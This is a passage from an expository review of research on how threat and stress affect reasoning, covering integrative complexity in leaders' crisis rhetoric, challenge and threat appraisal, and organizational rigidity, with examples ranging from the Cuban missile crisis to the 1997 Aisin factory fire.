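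Marceline Kroon and colleagues tested how accountability affects group decisions in 1991. Groups of students played prison administrators making three decisions about a riot. Those who expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally, took fewer risks and made better decisions. The effect was stronger when members were accountable as individuals and not just as a group. A year later, Kroon and colleagues had groups rank business school applicants. Accountability again led men to share influence more equally, but women shared it most equally when nobody was accountable. Kroon and colleagues also expected accountability to help groups that feared failure but not groups that were too optimistic.

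The evidence that better procedures improve group decisions is mixed. In 1993, Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. In a 1984 experiment, Esser and Michael Callaway at first found that instructions to consider every alternative made no difference. When they regrouped the data by how cohesive members said their groups were, they found that very cohesive groups without the instructions disagreed least and made the worst decisions. A follow-up a year later found that the instructions made groups take longer but did not improve their decisions.

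Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found a more encouraging example in the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jurors were cohesive and under stress, and they met most of Janis's other conditions for groupthink. Yet Neck and Moorhead found no symptoms of it, which they attributed mostly to the jury's methodical way of working.

Turner and colleagues warn that some of Janis's remedies could backfire. If members are trying to protect the group's image, an outside critic or a second meeting may make them more defensive. This seems at odds with Kroon's results, since accountability also exposes people to judgment. Perhaps people have a reason to raise doubts when they must answer individually, but a reason to hide them when their whole group is about to be embarrassed. An experiment could test this by giving some threatened groups an excuse, making members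 of others individually accountable, and comparing how many objections they raise.

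## The complexity of leaders' reasoning in international crises

Scoring what leaders said and wrote at the time can reduce the problem of hindsight in studies of groupthink. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 for how many perspectives a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. If threat makes leaders consider fewer alternatives, their scores should fall as a crisis gets worse.

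### Scoring a paragraph

The score has two parts, differentiation and integration (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003, *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*). Differentiation means recognizing more than one aspect of an issue, or more than one legitimate view of it. Integration means connecting these aspects or views, for example by describing a trade-off. Integration requires differentiation, so a text that only differentiates scores at most 3.

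Suppose four people are discussing the plan to build a bridge to the ferry company's island.

| Score | Invented statement | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Everyone knows this bridge is a disaster. We have to stop it, and there is nothing to discuss." | Accepts only one view |
| 3 | "The bridge would put our crews out of work. On the other hand, islanders who fall ill at night have good reason to want it." | Accepts two concerns but doesn't connect them |
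| 5 | "The bridge would put our crews out of work, but islanders need to reach the hospital at night. If we ran a dependable night boat, fewer of them would want a bridge, and more of our crews would keep their jobs." | Connects the two concerns through a plan that serves both |
| 7 | "Whether jobs and hospital access conflict depends on who pays for the night boat. Daytime fares pay for it now, so a bridge that took our daytime passengers would end the night boat too. If the county paid, the bridge could carry the daytime traffic while our crews worked at night. The winter mail is the same. A service that loses money lasts only as long as the money that supports it." | Uses a general principle to explain when the concerns conflict and when they don't |

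Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for passages that hint at the next level without quite reaching it.

Researchers usually pick at least five paragraphs at random for each leader and period, remove names and dates as far as they can, and shuffle the paragraphs. Scorers train until their scores correlate at 0.85 or better with an expert's. A word like "absolutely" may alert them to a possible score of 1, but they have to judge the whole paragraph. Average scores are often between 1 and 2, so much of this research is about whether leaders acknowledge a second legitimate view at all.

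A high complexity score doesn't mean that someone is right. In the 1930s, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, followed a complex policy of trying to deter Germany and reassure it at the same time. Winston Churchill held the simple view that the Nazis understood only force, and most experts now think he was right. Suedfeld and colleagues also mention the American moderates of the 1850s who opposed slavery but wanted to preserve the Union. They reasoned more complexly than the abolitionists and correctly predicted a terrible war, but few people today would take their side.

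Simple thinking can even be useful. Conway, Conway and Houck (2020), in *Validating Automated Integrative Complexity*, confirmed an earlier finding that smokers who went on to quit had talked more simply in counseling than those who tried and failed. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied more than 55,000 forecasts of world events with written explanations. Computer scores for integrative complexity were almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts (correlations no higher than 0.03). But luck strongly affects any one forecast, and earlier research had linked complexity to accuracy over many forecasts. A fall in complexity is therefore a sign of narrowing, but doesn't show that the narrowing did harm.

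### Messages before war and before peace

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977), in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, scored the complexity of diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war, in Europe in 1914 and in Korea in 1950. Governments settled the other three peacefully: the Agadir crisis of 1911 (in which Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco), the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Leaders' messages were significantly simpler in the crises that ended in war. As each crisis approached its climax, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

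Leaders faced a serious threat in all five crises, so threat alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Five crises is also a small sample. But later the same year, *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Ramirez, 1977) reported a similar pattern in United Nations speeches about the Middle East. Israeli and Arab speeches became simpler in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973.

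A larger comparison gives weaker support. *War Motives*, a set of University of Michigan course slides, pairs nine crises that led to war with nine similar ones that did not, such as Poland in 1939 with Munich in 1938. Complexity was higher in the peaceful crises, but the difference could be due to chance (p = .075). The difference in leaders' motives was much clearer. In crises that led to war, leaders talked more about power and less about friendly relations (p < .001). Leaders' motives may therefore predict war better than the complexity of what they say.

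### Kennedy's officials and Chamberlain's cabinet

Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, studied the officials whose deliberations Janis had admired. Kennedy's team kept reasoning at a moderate level of complexity through even the most dangerous moments. Complexity rose at first, as they realized how important the problem was and weighed solutions, then fell as options closed and no solution appeared. The hawks, who favored military action, scored about the same as the doves.

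The later fall seems to conflict with the 1977 finding that complexity increased toward the climax. But the 1977 study scored diplomatic messages between governments, while Guttieri and colleagues scored public and private remarks by American officials. The direction of change may depend on whose words researchers score.

President Kennedy and his brother Robert did not show the later fall in complexity. Suedfeld and colleagues note that both knew about a secret arrangement to withdraw American missiles from Turkey after the Soviet missiles left Cuba. The brothers were in as much danger as everyone else, but they may have found it easier to keep thinking because they could see a way out. This explanation is a guess based on only two people.

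Walker and Watson (1994) did similar work on the British government in *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises*. They scored Chamberlain's statements in cabinet and British messages to Germany from ten stages of decision-making in 1938 and 1939. Low complexity went with a competitive strategy in the messages to Germany and with high stress in cabinet. Chamberlain's complexity in cabinet changed significantly between the early and later stages of the Polish crisis, but not during the Munich crisis.

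A low score can therefore have different causes. Chamberlain may have sent Berlin a blunt message as a bargaining tactic, but he had less reason to use that tactic on his own ministers.

### Exhaustion or economy

Psychologists have two main explanations for these changes. The first, disruptive stress, is that complex thinking takes time, energy and attention, which a severe or prolonged crisis uses up. Exhausted leaders then look for a simple way to end the strain, which may be to attack. This explanation is close to the threat-rigidity model's account of individuals.

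The second explanation is Suedfeld's cognitive manager model, in which good decision-makers save their effort for problems that are important and difficult enough to deserve it. A president who considers every side of a minor appointment has less energy left for a war, so it makes sense to think simply about the appointment. On this account, a grave threat should make leaders' thinking more complex, as long as they have the time and energy.

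Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, combines the two explanations in a single curve. When a problem has no simple solution, the complexity of leaders' reasoning rises as they look for information. Complexity then levels off, and falls if the problem becomes too severe or leaders become exhausted.

Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, illustrates the last part of the curve. The complexity of his reasoning fell from 4.60 at Antietam in 1862 to 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran short of men and supplies. After he decided to surrender, it immediately rose to new highs and stayed there for the rest of his life. Evidently he had still been able to think complexly but had not been doing so.

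The curve fits Mikheil Saakashvili, the president of Georgia, less well. Suedfeld analyzed 1,255 paragraphs from his speeches and interviews in 2008. The curve predicts that complexity rises when a problem first appears, but Saakashvili's fell after Russia shot down a Georgian drone that spring. It then rose during negotiations and dropped steeply when war broke out in August.

Personal troubles seem to affect complexity differently from war. Suedfeld and colleagues report that men's complexity rises during an illness, a bereavement or the end of a marriage, then returns to its earlier level. Women's does not change in the same way. They suggest that people may feel they have more control over personal troubles than over wars. If so, the effect of a threat depends on whether people think they can do something about it.

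The combined account is plausible but rather hard to refute, because it can explain a rise in complexity as good management of effort and a fall as exhaustion. To test it properly, researchers would have to predict when complexity would fall before they scored any text, for example from how long leaders had been meeting and how little they had slept.

### Ninety-five heads of government

Human scorers can read only a small part of what leaders say, so Bradford Morrison, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, used AutoIC, a computer program that estimates integrative complexity. NSI's *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, the slides of a talk he gave in 2023, covers 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 heads of government of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union or Russia. Morrison matched these texts to a list of international crises from 1918 to 2019. Of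 the 175 crises that involved at least one of these countries, he had enough data for 142.

NSI's *Cognitive Threat States of Key Actors and the Psychology of International Crises* (2023), a summary of the talk, explains that each country has its own score for each crisis. In the Berlin crisis of 1958, for example, the American score was among the lowest and the Soviet score among the highest. Across all crises, scores ranged from 1.29 for the United States in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964 to 2.58 for Britain when Germany remilitarized the Rhineland in 1936.

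| What Morrison tested | Result | Coefficient | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether complexity predicts a crisis about two months later | Lower complexity came before crises | −1.07 | .01 |
| Complexity in crises that began with violence | Lower | −0.07 | .03 |
| Complexity when existence or grave damage was at stake | Higher | +0.11 | .01 |
| Whether complexity predicts how forcefully the country responds, from 1 to 4 | Lower complexity went with more forceful responses | −0.81 | .04 |

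The third result, that leaders reasoned slightly more complexly when their country might be destroyed or gravely damaged, conflicts with a simple threat-rigidity reading, in which a greater threat always narrows thinking. The cognitive manager model predicts this result, because no problem deserves more thought than such a threat. It also fits Charles Hermann's view that a serious threat makes officials search harder when they have time. Leaders reasoned more simply in crises that began with violence, perhaps because a violent attack usually demands a quick response.

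However, the difference of 0.11 is small, about a twelfth of the range between the crises with the simplest and most complex reasoning. In Morrison's model, a violent start to a crisis would cancel more than half of that difference. He accounted for how complexly each leader usually spoke, but he compared crises only with other crises, so his result doesn't show that leaders facing destruction reasoned more complexly than they did in calm times.

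Lee's and Saakashvili's reasoning also became simpler when the Confederacy and Georgia were in grave danger. Both were fighting a war at the time, so the violence may have outweighed the effect of the stakes. Neither their cases nor Morrison's data show whether control was constricted, since a leader can reason complexly while consulting hardly anyone. Evidence about heads of government in crises is at best indirect evidence about AI safety organizations, even though many members of these organizations also believe that human existence is at stake.

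The first result in the table leaves open whether narrow thinking or the crisis comes first. Leaders who see only one side of a dispute may blunder into crises. Alternatively, tension may already have been rising, or a leader may have chosen to start the crisis. Muurlink and colleagues found a similar problem in fast-growing firms.

The last result disappeared when Morrison accounted for how the crisis began and how grave the threat was. In his dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence* (2024), he then tested two opposing ideas. Leaders who reason more complexly might avoid violence because they are better at finding solutions both sides can accept, or leaders who reason more simply might avoid it because they look determined, which deters attackers. Lower complexity went with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more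 deaths, which favors the first idea. But complexity did not significantly predict who started the violence or who got what they wanted.

### From words to thoughts

All of these studies infer how leaders think from what they say, but speechwriters may have chosen the words. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, cite a study of Canadian prime ministers whose prepared and spontaneous speeches had the same average complexity. Leaders also edit important drafts and tend to hire writers who think as they do. Some speeches are still weaker evidence of a leader's thinking. Japanese prime ministers, for example, often simply deliver what officials have written.

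Leaders may also speak simply on purpose. A president who wants an opponent to back down has good reason to sound immovable, even if he expresses doubts in private. If complexity falls only because of such tactics, it should fall in public statements but not in private ones. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found this difference and three that did not. One of the two is the study of Kennedy's officials, whose private statements were more complex than their public ones. Even private remarks can be tactical, though, because officials try to impress their colleagues and may expect historians to read their diaries.

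Tactics can't fully explain why the complexity of leaders' statements falls in a crisis. A government planning a surprise attack should want to sound reasonable and open to compromise, but Suedfeld and Bluck (1988), in *Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks*, found that a drop in complexity may be a warning of one. The complexity of students' reasoning also fell when an experimenter exposed them to stressful noise. During periods of severe stress in society, complexity fell even among novelists, scientists and presidents of the American Psychological Association, who were not trying to deter anyone.

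The attackers' complexity fell before the surprise attacks, but the victims' did not, and the cause is unclear. Perhaps the attackers felt threatened and narrowed their thinking, while the victims suspected nothing and so felt no threat. Or perhaps the attackers had already decided to attack, and their language became simpler because they had less reason to discuss alternatives. But Lee's complexity rose after he decided to surrender, so a firm decision doesn't always lower complexity.

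Complexity also depends on a leader's position. Canadian members of parliament speak more complexly when their party is in government than when it is in opposition, perhaps because a government has to defend its policies while an opposition can simply attack them. A researcher who compared a leader's speeches before and after an election could easily mistake this difference for an effect of stress.

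### Can a computer score complexity?

Morrison's results also depend on AutoIC, which starts every passage at a score of 1 and adds points for words and phrases on a list of more than 3,500 roots. "On the other hand" adds two points because it nearly always signals a second perspective. A passage can't score above 3 unless it contains phrases that suggest integration, such as "proportional to" or "integrated with."

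Conway and colleagues, who include the program's developers, report that the program's scores correlate with those of human experts at about 0.46 for single paragraphs and 0.82 for whole documents. The document figure is higher because errors in individual paragraphs partly cancel out. It is probably the better guide to Morrison's study, which averaged many paragraphs for each crisis. The program also reproduced a finding that American presidents' annual speeches become simpler over their first term, but the effect was 0.06 standard deviations instead of 0.33. It did not reproduce the finding that this pattern differed between presidents who won re-election and those who lost.

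Other programs have done worse. Suedfeld compared human scores with those from Profiler Plus, which counts words like "possibly" and "certainly," and found a correlation of only about 0.13 overall and essentially zero for the more complex passages. Gloria Baker-Brown and colleagues, who wrote the standard scoring manual, had warned that scoring could not be reduced to simple content analysis. *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) notes this warning before proposing its own program.

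Averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. American presidents' speeches have become simpler over the centuries, partly because presidents now speak more to the public than to a small elite, according to *Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, a study of 381,609 political speeches. Morrison's adjustment for each leader's usual complexity should remove much of this trend, but it would not correct for differences in the vocabulary that higher-stakes crises call for. For example, AutoIC may credit a prime minister with connecting two perspectives when he has only announced that British forces are now "integrated with" those of an ally. If leaders say such things more often when their country's survival is at stake, these scoring errors could produce some or all of the 0.11 difference.

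Unlike word lists, language models can take account of context. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score each forecaster's explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as oversimplifying or weighing opposing views. These scores predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts better than the older computer measures did, with a correlation of 0.19 instead of 0.06. The scoring cost about 0.7 cents per explanation. At that price, a researcher could rescore all 1.3 million of Morrison's paragraphs for roughly $9,000, then have human experts check a sample from the most serious crises.

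## Challenge and threat appraisal

Suedfeld and colleagues suspected that a threat affects people's reasoning differently when they feel able to do something about it. The biopsychosocial model of challenge and threat, which the psychologist James Blascovich and his colleagues proposed in the 1990s, makes a similar claim about how individuals respond to pressure. In this model, people facing a difficult task weigh its demands against their resources for meeting them. If the model is right, two people in the same danger may think quite differently, which could explain why some threatened people become rigid and others don't.

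### Demands and resources

The model covers tasks that matter to a person and require them to act, such as an exam or a job interview. The person weighs the demands of the task, which include effort, uncertainty and danger, against their resources, which include skill, knowledge and help from other people. They enter a challenge state if they judge their resources sufficient and a threat state if they don't. These states are two ends of a scale, and many people fall in between. According to *Understanding Police Performance Under Stress*, a review of research on police officers, people make these judgments mostly automatically and revise them as the situation changes.

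Suppose the ferry company will close unless it wins a county grant, and two clerks, Ana and Ben, must each write half of the application by Friday. They have the same skills and free time, and both will lose their jobs if the company closes. But Ana keeps thinking of an application that succeeded, while Ben keeps thinking of one the county rejected.

Researchers often measure this difference with two questions. In *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context*, Behnke, Lakens and colleagues (2024) asked computer gamers to rate from 1 to 6 how demanding they expected a match to be and how able they were to cope with it. They then subtracted the demand rating from the coping rating. Ana and Ben both rate the demands of the application at 5. Ana rates her ability to cope at 6, so she scores +1 and is in a challenge state. Ben rates his at 2, so he scores −3 and is in a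 threat state.

Researchers also look for the two states in the heart and blood vessels. Ana's and Ben's hearts both beat faster and harder than at rest, which shows only that they are engaged in the task. To distinguish challenge from threat, researchers use two other measures. Cardiac output is the amount of blood the heart pumps in a minute. Total peripheral resistance is how strongly the body's blood vessels resist the flow, which rises when the vessels narrow.

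Fonseca, Blascovich and Garcia-Marques (2014), in *Challenge and threat motivation*, explain that in a challenge state, adrenaline lowers resistance and cardiac output rises. In a threat state, the body also releases the hormone cortisol, which counteracts these effects. Resistance then stays about the same or rises, and cardiac output stays about the same or falls. Average blood pressure is roughly cardiac output multiplied by resistance, so it can rise in both states, as these invented figures show:

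| | At rest | Ana (challenge) | Ben (threat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac output (liters per minute) | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Total peripheral resistance (mmHg per liter per minute) | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | 90 | 96 | 100 |

Some studies put the changes in both measures on a common scale and subtract resistance from output to get a single index. This index only loosely matches people's self-reports, so a study can find a challenge state by one method and not the other.

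### Danger without a threat state

Ana and Ben both expect serious harm if the application fails, so both are under threat as the 1981 article defined it, but only Ben is in a threat state. In the biopsychosocial model, danger is one demand among several, and a person in grave danger can still be in a challenge state if they judge that they have enough skill, time or help to meet it.

People can also enter a threat state when their vital interests are hardly at risk. In an experiment that Fonseca and colleagues describe, people who expected to sing the American national anthem on camera showed the cardiovascular pattern of a threat state, though the main risk was embarrassment.

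The model applies poorly to people who can't act at all. A passenger on a ferry in a storm may be terrified, but has no task to weigh their resources against. Critics also question whether a single scale is enough. Uphill and colleagues (2019), in *Challenge and Threat*, proposed that a person can be challenged, threatened, both at once or neither. Ana might be sure of her writing and still dread Friday, and a score of +1 wouldn't show both.

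### How much the two states affect performance

*The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes*, a review published in the EXCLI Journal in 2025, combined 62 studies with 7,418 participants. Most participants were young adults, and the tasks included arithmetic, exams, darts and computer games. People nearer the challenge end of the scale performed only slightly better on average.

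| Measure | Number of results | Average correlation with performance (95% confidence interval) | Likely range of true correlations in similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own ratings of demands and resources | 121 | 0.16 (0.12 to 0.21) | −0.13 to 0.43 |
| Combined cardiovascular index | 73 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | −0.24 to 0.42 |
| Total peripheral resistance | 61 | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) | −0.35 to 0.17 |
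| Cardiac output | 68 | 0.06 (0.00 to 0.13) | −0.25 to 0.36 |

The correlation for resistance is negative because lower resistance indicates challenge. The result for cardiac output just misses statistical significance. Even the largest correlation, 0.16, is weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55 percent of people with above-average ratings would perform above average, compared with 45 percent of everyone else.

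The wide ranges in the last column suggest that a threat state goes with better performance in some settings. However, these ranges conflict with the review's breakdown of the variation, which attributes nearly all of it to chance and so implies much narrower ranges. The reported ranges are probably more reliable, because the usual formula, applied to the review's test statistics, attributes roughly half to two-thirds of the variation to real differences between studies. Age, gender and year of publication did not explain these differences.

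Publication bias doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Two of the review's five checks showed signs of it, but one of those suggested that missing studies had made the cardiovascular effects look too small. Results also did not shrink over the years, whereas they often do when early studies exaggerate an effect.

A bigger problem is establishing cause and effect, because only five of the studies randomly assigned people to a challenge group or a threat group and confirmed that this had changed their state. In most of the others, people who thought they were good at the task may have done better because they were more skilled. Some experiments do find large effects. In one that the review could not include in its averages, all ten cricketers in the challenge group completed a task, but only one of ten in the threat group did. With so few players, the true difference could be much smaller.

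Very few studies follow people for longer than a single test. In 2004, Blascovich and colleagues found that athletes' cardiovascular responses predicted how well they played over a season. Twenty years later, Jewiss and colleagues failed to replicate this with 38 cricketers.

### Teaching people to see stress differently

If perceived resources affect performance, teaching people to see their resources as greater should help them do better. *A synergistic mindsets intervention protects adolescents from stress* (Yeager, Bryan and colleagues, 2022) tested a 30-minute online lesson in six randomized experiments with American students. The lesson taught that people can develop their abilities through effort, and that a racing heart and sweaty palms are signs of the body preparing to perform well.

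In one experiment, 755 undergraduates took a difficult timed quiz one to three days after this lesson about stress or a control lesson. Students who had taken the stress lesson saw the quiz 0.39 standard deviations less negatively than the control group. At another quiz three weeks later, the difference had fallen to 0.18.

The lesson also affected students physically. In two experiments, students gave a speech about their own strengths and weaknesses to an audience trained to frown and sigh. Yeager and colleagues preregistered the second experiment, recording their plans in advance. In that experiment, students who had taken the full lesson had peripheral resistance 0.44 standard deviations lower during the speech than the control group. This comparison involved only 39 students who took the full lesson and 44 controls, because the 200 participants were split into four groups. The other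 two groups learned only about ability or only about stress, and neither half of the lesson worked reliably alone.

In a more ambitious test, Behnke and colleagues adapted the lesson for 300 players of the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The players practiced for two weeks and then competed for cash prizes of up to about $600. Those who had taken the lesson came to see stress as less harmful and judged the tournament less negatively. But their peripheral resistance was no different from the control group's (a standardized effect of 0.00), and they played no better (0.03). The experiment was large enough to rule out any effect on performance that the researchers considered worthwhile.

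Their explanation is that the players enjoyed the tournament and weren't very stressed, so the lesson had little to correct. This is plausible, since Yeager's students had to face a hostile audience. But players whose resistance rose more before a match played slightly better, which is the opposite of what the model predicts, and low stress doesn't obviously explain that.

*Effectiveness of stress arousal reappraisal and stress-is-enhancing mindset interventions on task performance* (Bosshard and Gomez, 2024) combined 44 results from randomized trials with 5,638 participants. The interventions improved performance by 0.23 standard deviations on average. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some unsuccessful studies were never published. When Bosshard and Gomez corrected for this, the average fell to 0.14. They estimated that the effect in a new study could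 be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.65.

These lessons seem to change what people say about stress more reliably than how their bodies respond to it. *The efficacy of stress reappraisal interventions on stress responsivity*, a 2019 review, found no overall benefit when it combined all measures of stress, though people did report feeling better. *Examining the Impact of Acute Exercise and Arousal Reappraisal on Stressor‐Evoked Psychological and Cardiovascular Responses* (2026) found that people who had learned to reinterpret their stress saw it more positively but had the same cardiovascular responses as the other participants. If the lessons do improve performance, it may not be by producing a challenge state.

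Yeager and colleagues limit their claims to ordinary pressures that help people learn, such as hard courses. They did not design the lesson to change how people see serious and uncontrollable harms.

### Open minds and careless reading

Most of these results provide little evidence about rigidity, because a person can score well at darts or arithmetic without considering alternatives. The closest evidence on decisions comes from *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, 2013), a dissertation that applied the biopsychosocial model to disagreements within groups and explicitly linked the model to threat-rigidity.

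In the first of three studies, 40 people wrote about a recent stressful event, half about one in which they had felt in control and half about one in which they hadn't. The two groups rated their events as about equally stressful (5.80 and 6.10 out of 7), but the first group reported much more control (5.95 versus 2.85). All of them then imagined preferring one of four options for a project while two co-workers preferred others.

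People who had recalled a lack of control said they would hold on to their own opinion more firmly (an average of 4.62 out of 7, compared with 3.86) and rely more on their own information (3.97, compared with 3.17). These differences are large for such a brief exercise, and they distinguish the effect of lack of control from that of stress in general. But people were only predicting what they would do in an imaginary disagreement.

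The other two studies used a real task, in which each participant received only part of the information, and that part pointed to a wrong answer. Two teammates working for the experimenter disagreed with the participant and supplied the missing facts. People who felt more threatened by the disagreement again clung more to their first choice and favored their own information. De Wit found this with self-reports in both studies and with cardiovascular measures in the second. In these two studies, though, people weren't randomly assigned to feel threatened, so it may be that stubborn people find disagreement more threatening.

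De Wit also cites a 2009 experiment by Kassam and colleagues on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to the first number they hear. People with the cardiovascular pattern of a threat state stayed closer to that number.

Fonseca and colleagues found evidence that people in a challenge state read less carefully. They had 52 students judge which of two shapes was larger, in either an easy game meant to make them feel challenged or a difficult one meant to make them feel threatened. The students then read either strong or weak arguments against restricting industry to reduce acid rain. Students who played the easy game were no more persuaded by the strong arguments than by the weak ones, which suggests that they had not read carefully. The same effect appeared in a second experiment, even with an observer there to keep the students engaged. However, the game only modestly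 affected how capable students felt, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057).

Fonseca and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which threatened people also did better on careful work. In one, the people who expected to sing the anthem remembered more words from a list than those who expected only to read the anthem aloud. In the other, threatened people made fewer mistakes when adding and subtracting numbers that flashed on a screen.

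Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who feel well equipped use whatever answer is already available instead of working out a new one. That answer is often the dominant response, which threat-rigidity theory predicts people will give under threat. Both findings could be right if a challenge state makes people more willing to change their minds in an argument but less thorough when they read alone. No experiment has directly compared arguing with reading alone.

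### From a test to a strategy

Unlike an hour-long quiz that a student takes alone and soon gets back graded, an organization's strategy involves many people, takes years and may not show its results until it is too late to change course. The 2025 review included one cooperative computer game but no study of a group choosing a strategy. De Wit came closest to studying real group decisions, but tested one participant at a time, with teammates who followed instructions. None of these studies counted how many alternatives a team considered, so there is no direct evidence that a challenge state broadens a team's search.

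The difference in time scale is another difficulty. Behnke and colleagues took their main cardiovascular measure during the last minute before a match, but the ferry company's owner had two years to prepare for the bridge. Her view of her resources could have changed many times in those years, so a cardiovascular reading from one morning would reveal little about how she spent them.

Slow feedback also lets people misjudge their resources for longer. A darts player sees every miss, but the ferry owner had no such warning. She was counting on the islanders' loyalty, so under the model she would probably have been in a challenge state. Her confidence was mistaken, and if Fonseca and colleagues are right, it may also have made her read a traffic forecast less carefully. Whether the company survives still depends on the resources she actually has.

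The biopsychosocial model still adds a useful condition to threat-rigidity, which is that expected harm should narrow people's thinking mainly when they judge their resources insufficient. Two earlier results fit this. President Kennedy and his brother, who knew of a possible way out of the missile crisis, kept reasoning in complex ways when other officials did not. Kamphuis's trained cadets worked together well under a threat that disrupted untrained teams. Neither result is a real test, because both groups actually had better resources, rather than only believing they did. AI safety organizations could likewise narrow their thinking mainly when their staff feel unable to affect the outcome.

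It also conflicts somewhat with the 1981 model, in which a group that expects to beat an outside threat becomes more uniform. Confidence might make each member more open to other views while giving the group less reason to look for any. Researchers could test this by repeating Kamphuis's oxygen experiment with equally trained teams, telling half that similar teams had coped well and the other half that similar teams had struggled. The software could record how many messages each team opened, and observers could count the routes each team considered. If only the discouraged teams narrowed their search, perceived resources would be the cause.

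## Crises that made organizations more flexible

An organization under threat can also change faster than one that isn't. Some have replaced their methods within days of a disaster. Others have spent heavily on something new and then run it just as they ran the old business. The 2018 review *Organizational change and rigidity during crisis* treats this mixture of change and rigidity as a paradox.

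### Newspapers and the web

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of eight newspapers is the best-known example of this mixture of rigidity and flexibility. Gilbert drew on interviews, internal documents and events he observed as the papers responded to digital publishing. At first the papers put little money into the web, a pattern called resource rigidity. Once managers saw the web as a threat to the printed paper, they released money they had withheld.

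But the same sense of threat increased the newspapers' routine rigidity, and they ran their online ventures like print. For example, a newspaper might hire forty people for its website, then have them post the morning's articles and sell the usual advertisements to the usual customers. It would have changed its budget a great deal while working in almost the same way as before.

Threat-rigidity therefore predicted the newspapers' methods but not their spending. Prospect theory, in which people take risks to avoid a loss, better explains the spending. Gilbert's account is more convincing because it uses documents and observed events as well as interviews, and managers who have already spent the money may remember being more alarmed than they were. Still, eight newspapers can't show how common the pattern is in other industries.

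Gilbert's follow-up, *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit*, traced one newspaper organization over a longer period and found a way around the problem. If the company set up a separate unit for digital publishing, that unit could see digital publishing as an opportunity while the parent still saw it as a threat. The parent kept funding the unit because it felt threatened, and the unit was free to behave differently. This made the senior managers' job harder, because they had to deal with the inconsistencies between the two.

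The ferry company could have tried something similar when the government announced the bridge. Fear of the bridge might have persuaded the owner to pay for a freight service to the second island. If she had run it herself, she might have given it the same timetable and crews as the passenger service. But a separate manager with no passengers to lose could have planned it around the freight. The owner would then have had to keep deciding which service got the better boat.

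A later study contradicts part of this. Gilbert had concluded that managers must perceive a threat before they release money, and that perceiving one is enough. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and colleagues repeated the work with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest from the business school ESCP, they found that a single scale from threat to opportunity could not explain what the companies did. They instead considered separately whether managers expected a loss or a gain and how much control managers thought they had.

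Managers who expected a loss released money only if they felt a medium level of control. Perhaps those who felt helpless thought spending would not help, while those who felt fully in control thought it unnecessary. Managers who expected a worthwhile gain also released money, as long as they felt some control, so it did not take a threat to make them spend. Separate units helped here too, because people in them came to see a gain within their control and experimented more.

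These results fit research on challenge and threat, which holds that people's response to danger depends on what they think they can do about it. They also support George and colleagues' view that losing resources and losing control are different kinds of threat. But two scales can describe many more outcomes than one, and a good fit is easier to find when the case studies come from only two industries. Nobody has shown that managers' answers to the two questions predict in advance which companies will invest.

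### The fire at Aisin

A fire broke out at 4:18 a.m. on Saturday, 1 February 1997, in a factory owned by Aisin Seiki, a Japanese maker of car parts. By nine o'clock it had almost completely destroyed the lines that made proportioning valves, which help prevent skidding by controlling the pressure on the rear brakes. The valve was the size of a pack of cigarettes and cost no more than 1,400 yen, but nearly every Toyota needed one and no other factory made them. Toyota's just-in-time production keeps stocks low, so it had only enough valves for two or three days. Replacing the special machines that made them could take months.

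Nishiguchi and Beaudet (1997), in *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group*, reconstructed the recovery from interviews with managers at six of the companies involved. Toyota closed almost all its assembly plants on the Tuesday and Wednesday, and began to reopen them on Thursday. By the following Monday they were all producing again, at 13,000 to 14,000 vehicles a day, and a week later they reached the planned 15,500. Aisin was then making less than a tenth of the valves itself. Sixty-two firms, including the sewing machine maker Brother, had answered its call for help, and most had never made the valves before.

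Aisin kept control of what the firms produced. Its managers set up an emergency unit at 5:30, while the factory was still burning, and an hour later divided the unit into four teams. Aisin asked its customers which of the more than 100 main types of valve they needed first, and kept final assembly and inspection for itself. Toyota could have insisted on being served before other carmakers, but chose not to.

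How to make the valves was up to each firm. Aisin could not have told them, because its expertise was in the machines that had burned. The firms had to use machining centers, general-purpose machines that can make many different parts but make each one slowly. They organized the work in very different ways:

| Firm | Usual products | How it organized the work | First trial valve |
|---|---|---|---|
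| Koritsu Sangyo | Transmission parts | Put the valves ahead of everything else | 3 February |
| Denso | Electrical and electronic car parts | Sent other work to outside firms to free about 40 machining centers | 5 February |
| Toyota | Cars | Used the division that builds prototypes and maintains machinery | 5 February |
| Taiho Kogyo | Engine bearings | Shared the work with 11 suppliers and did the final steps itself | 5 February |
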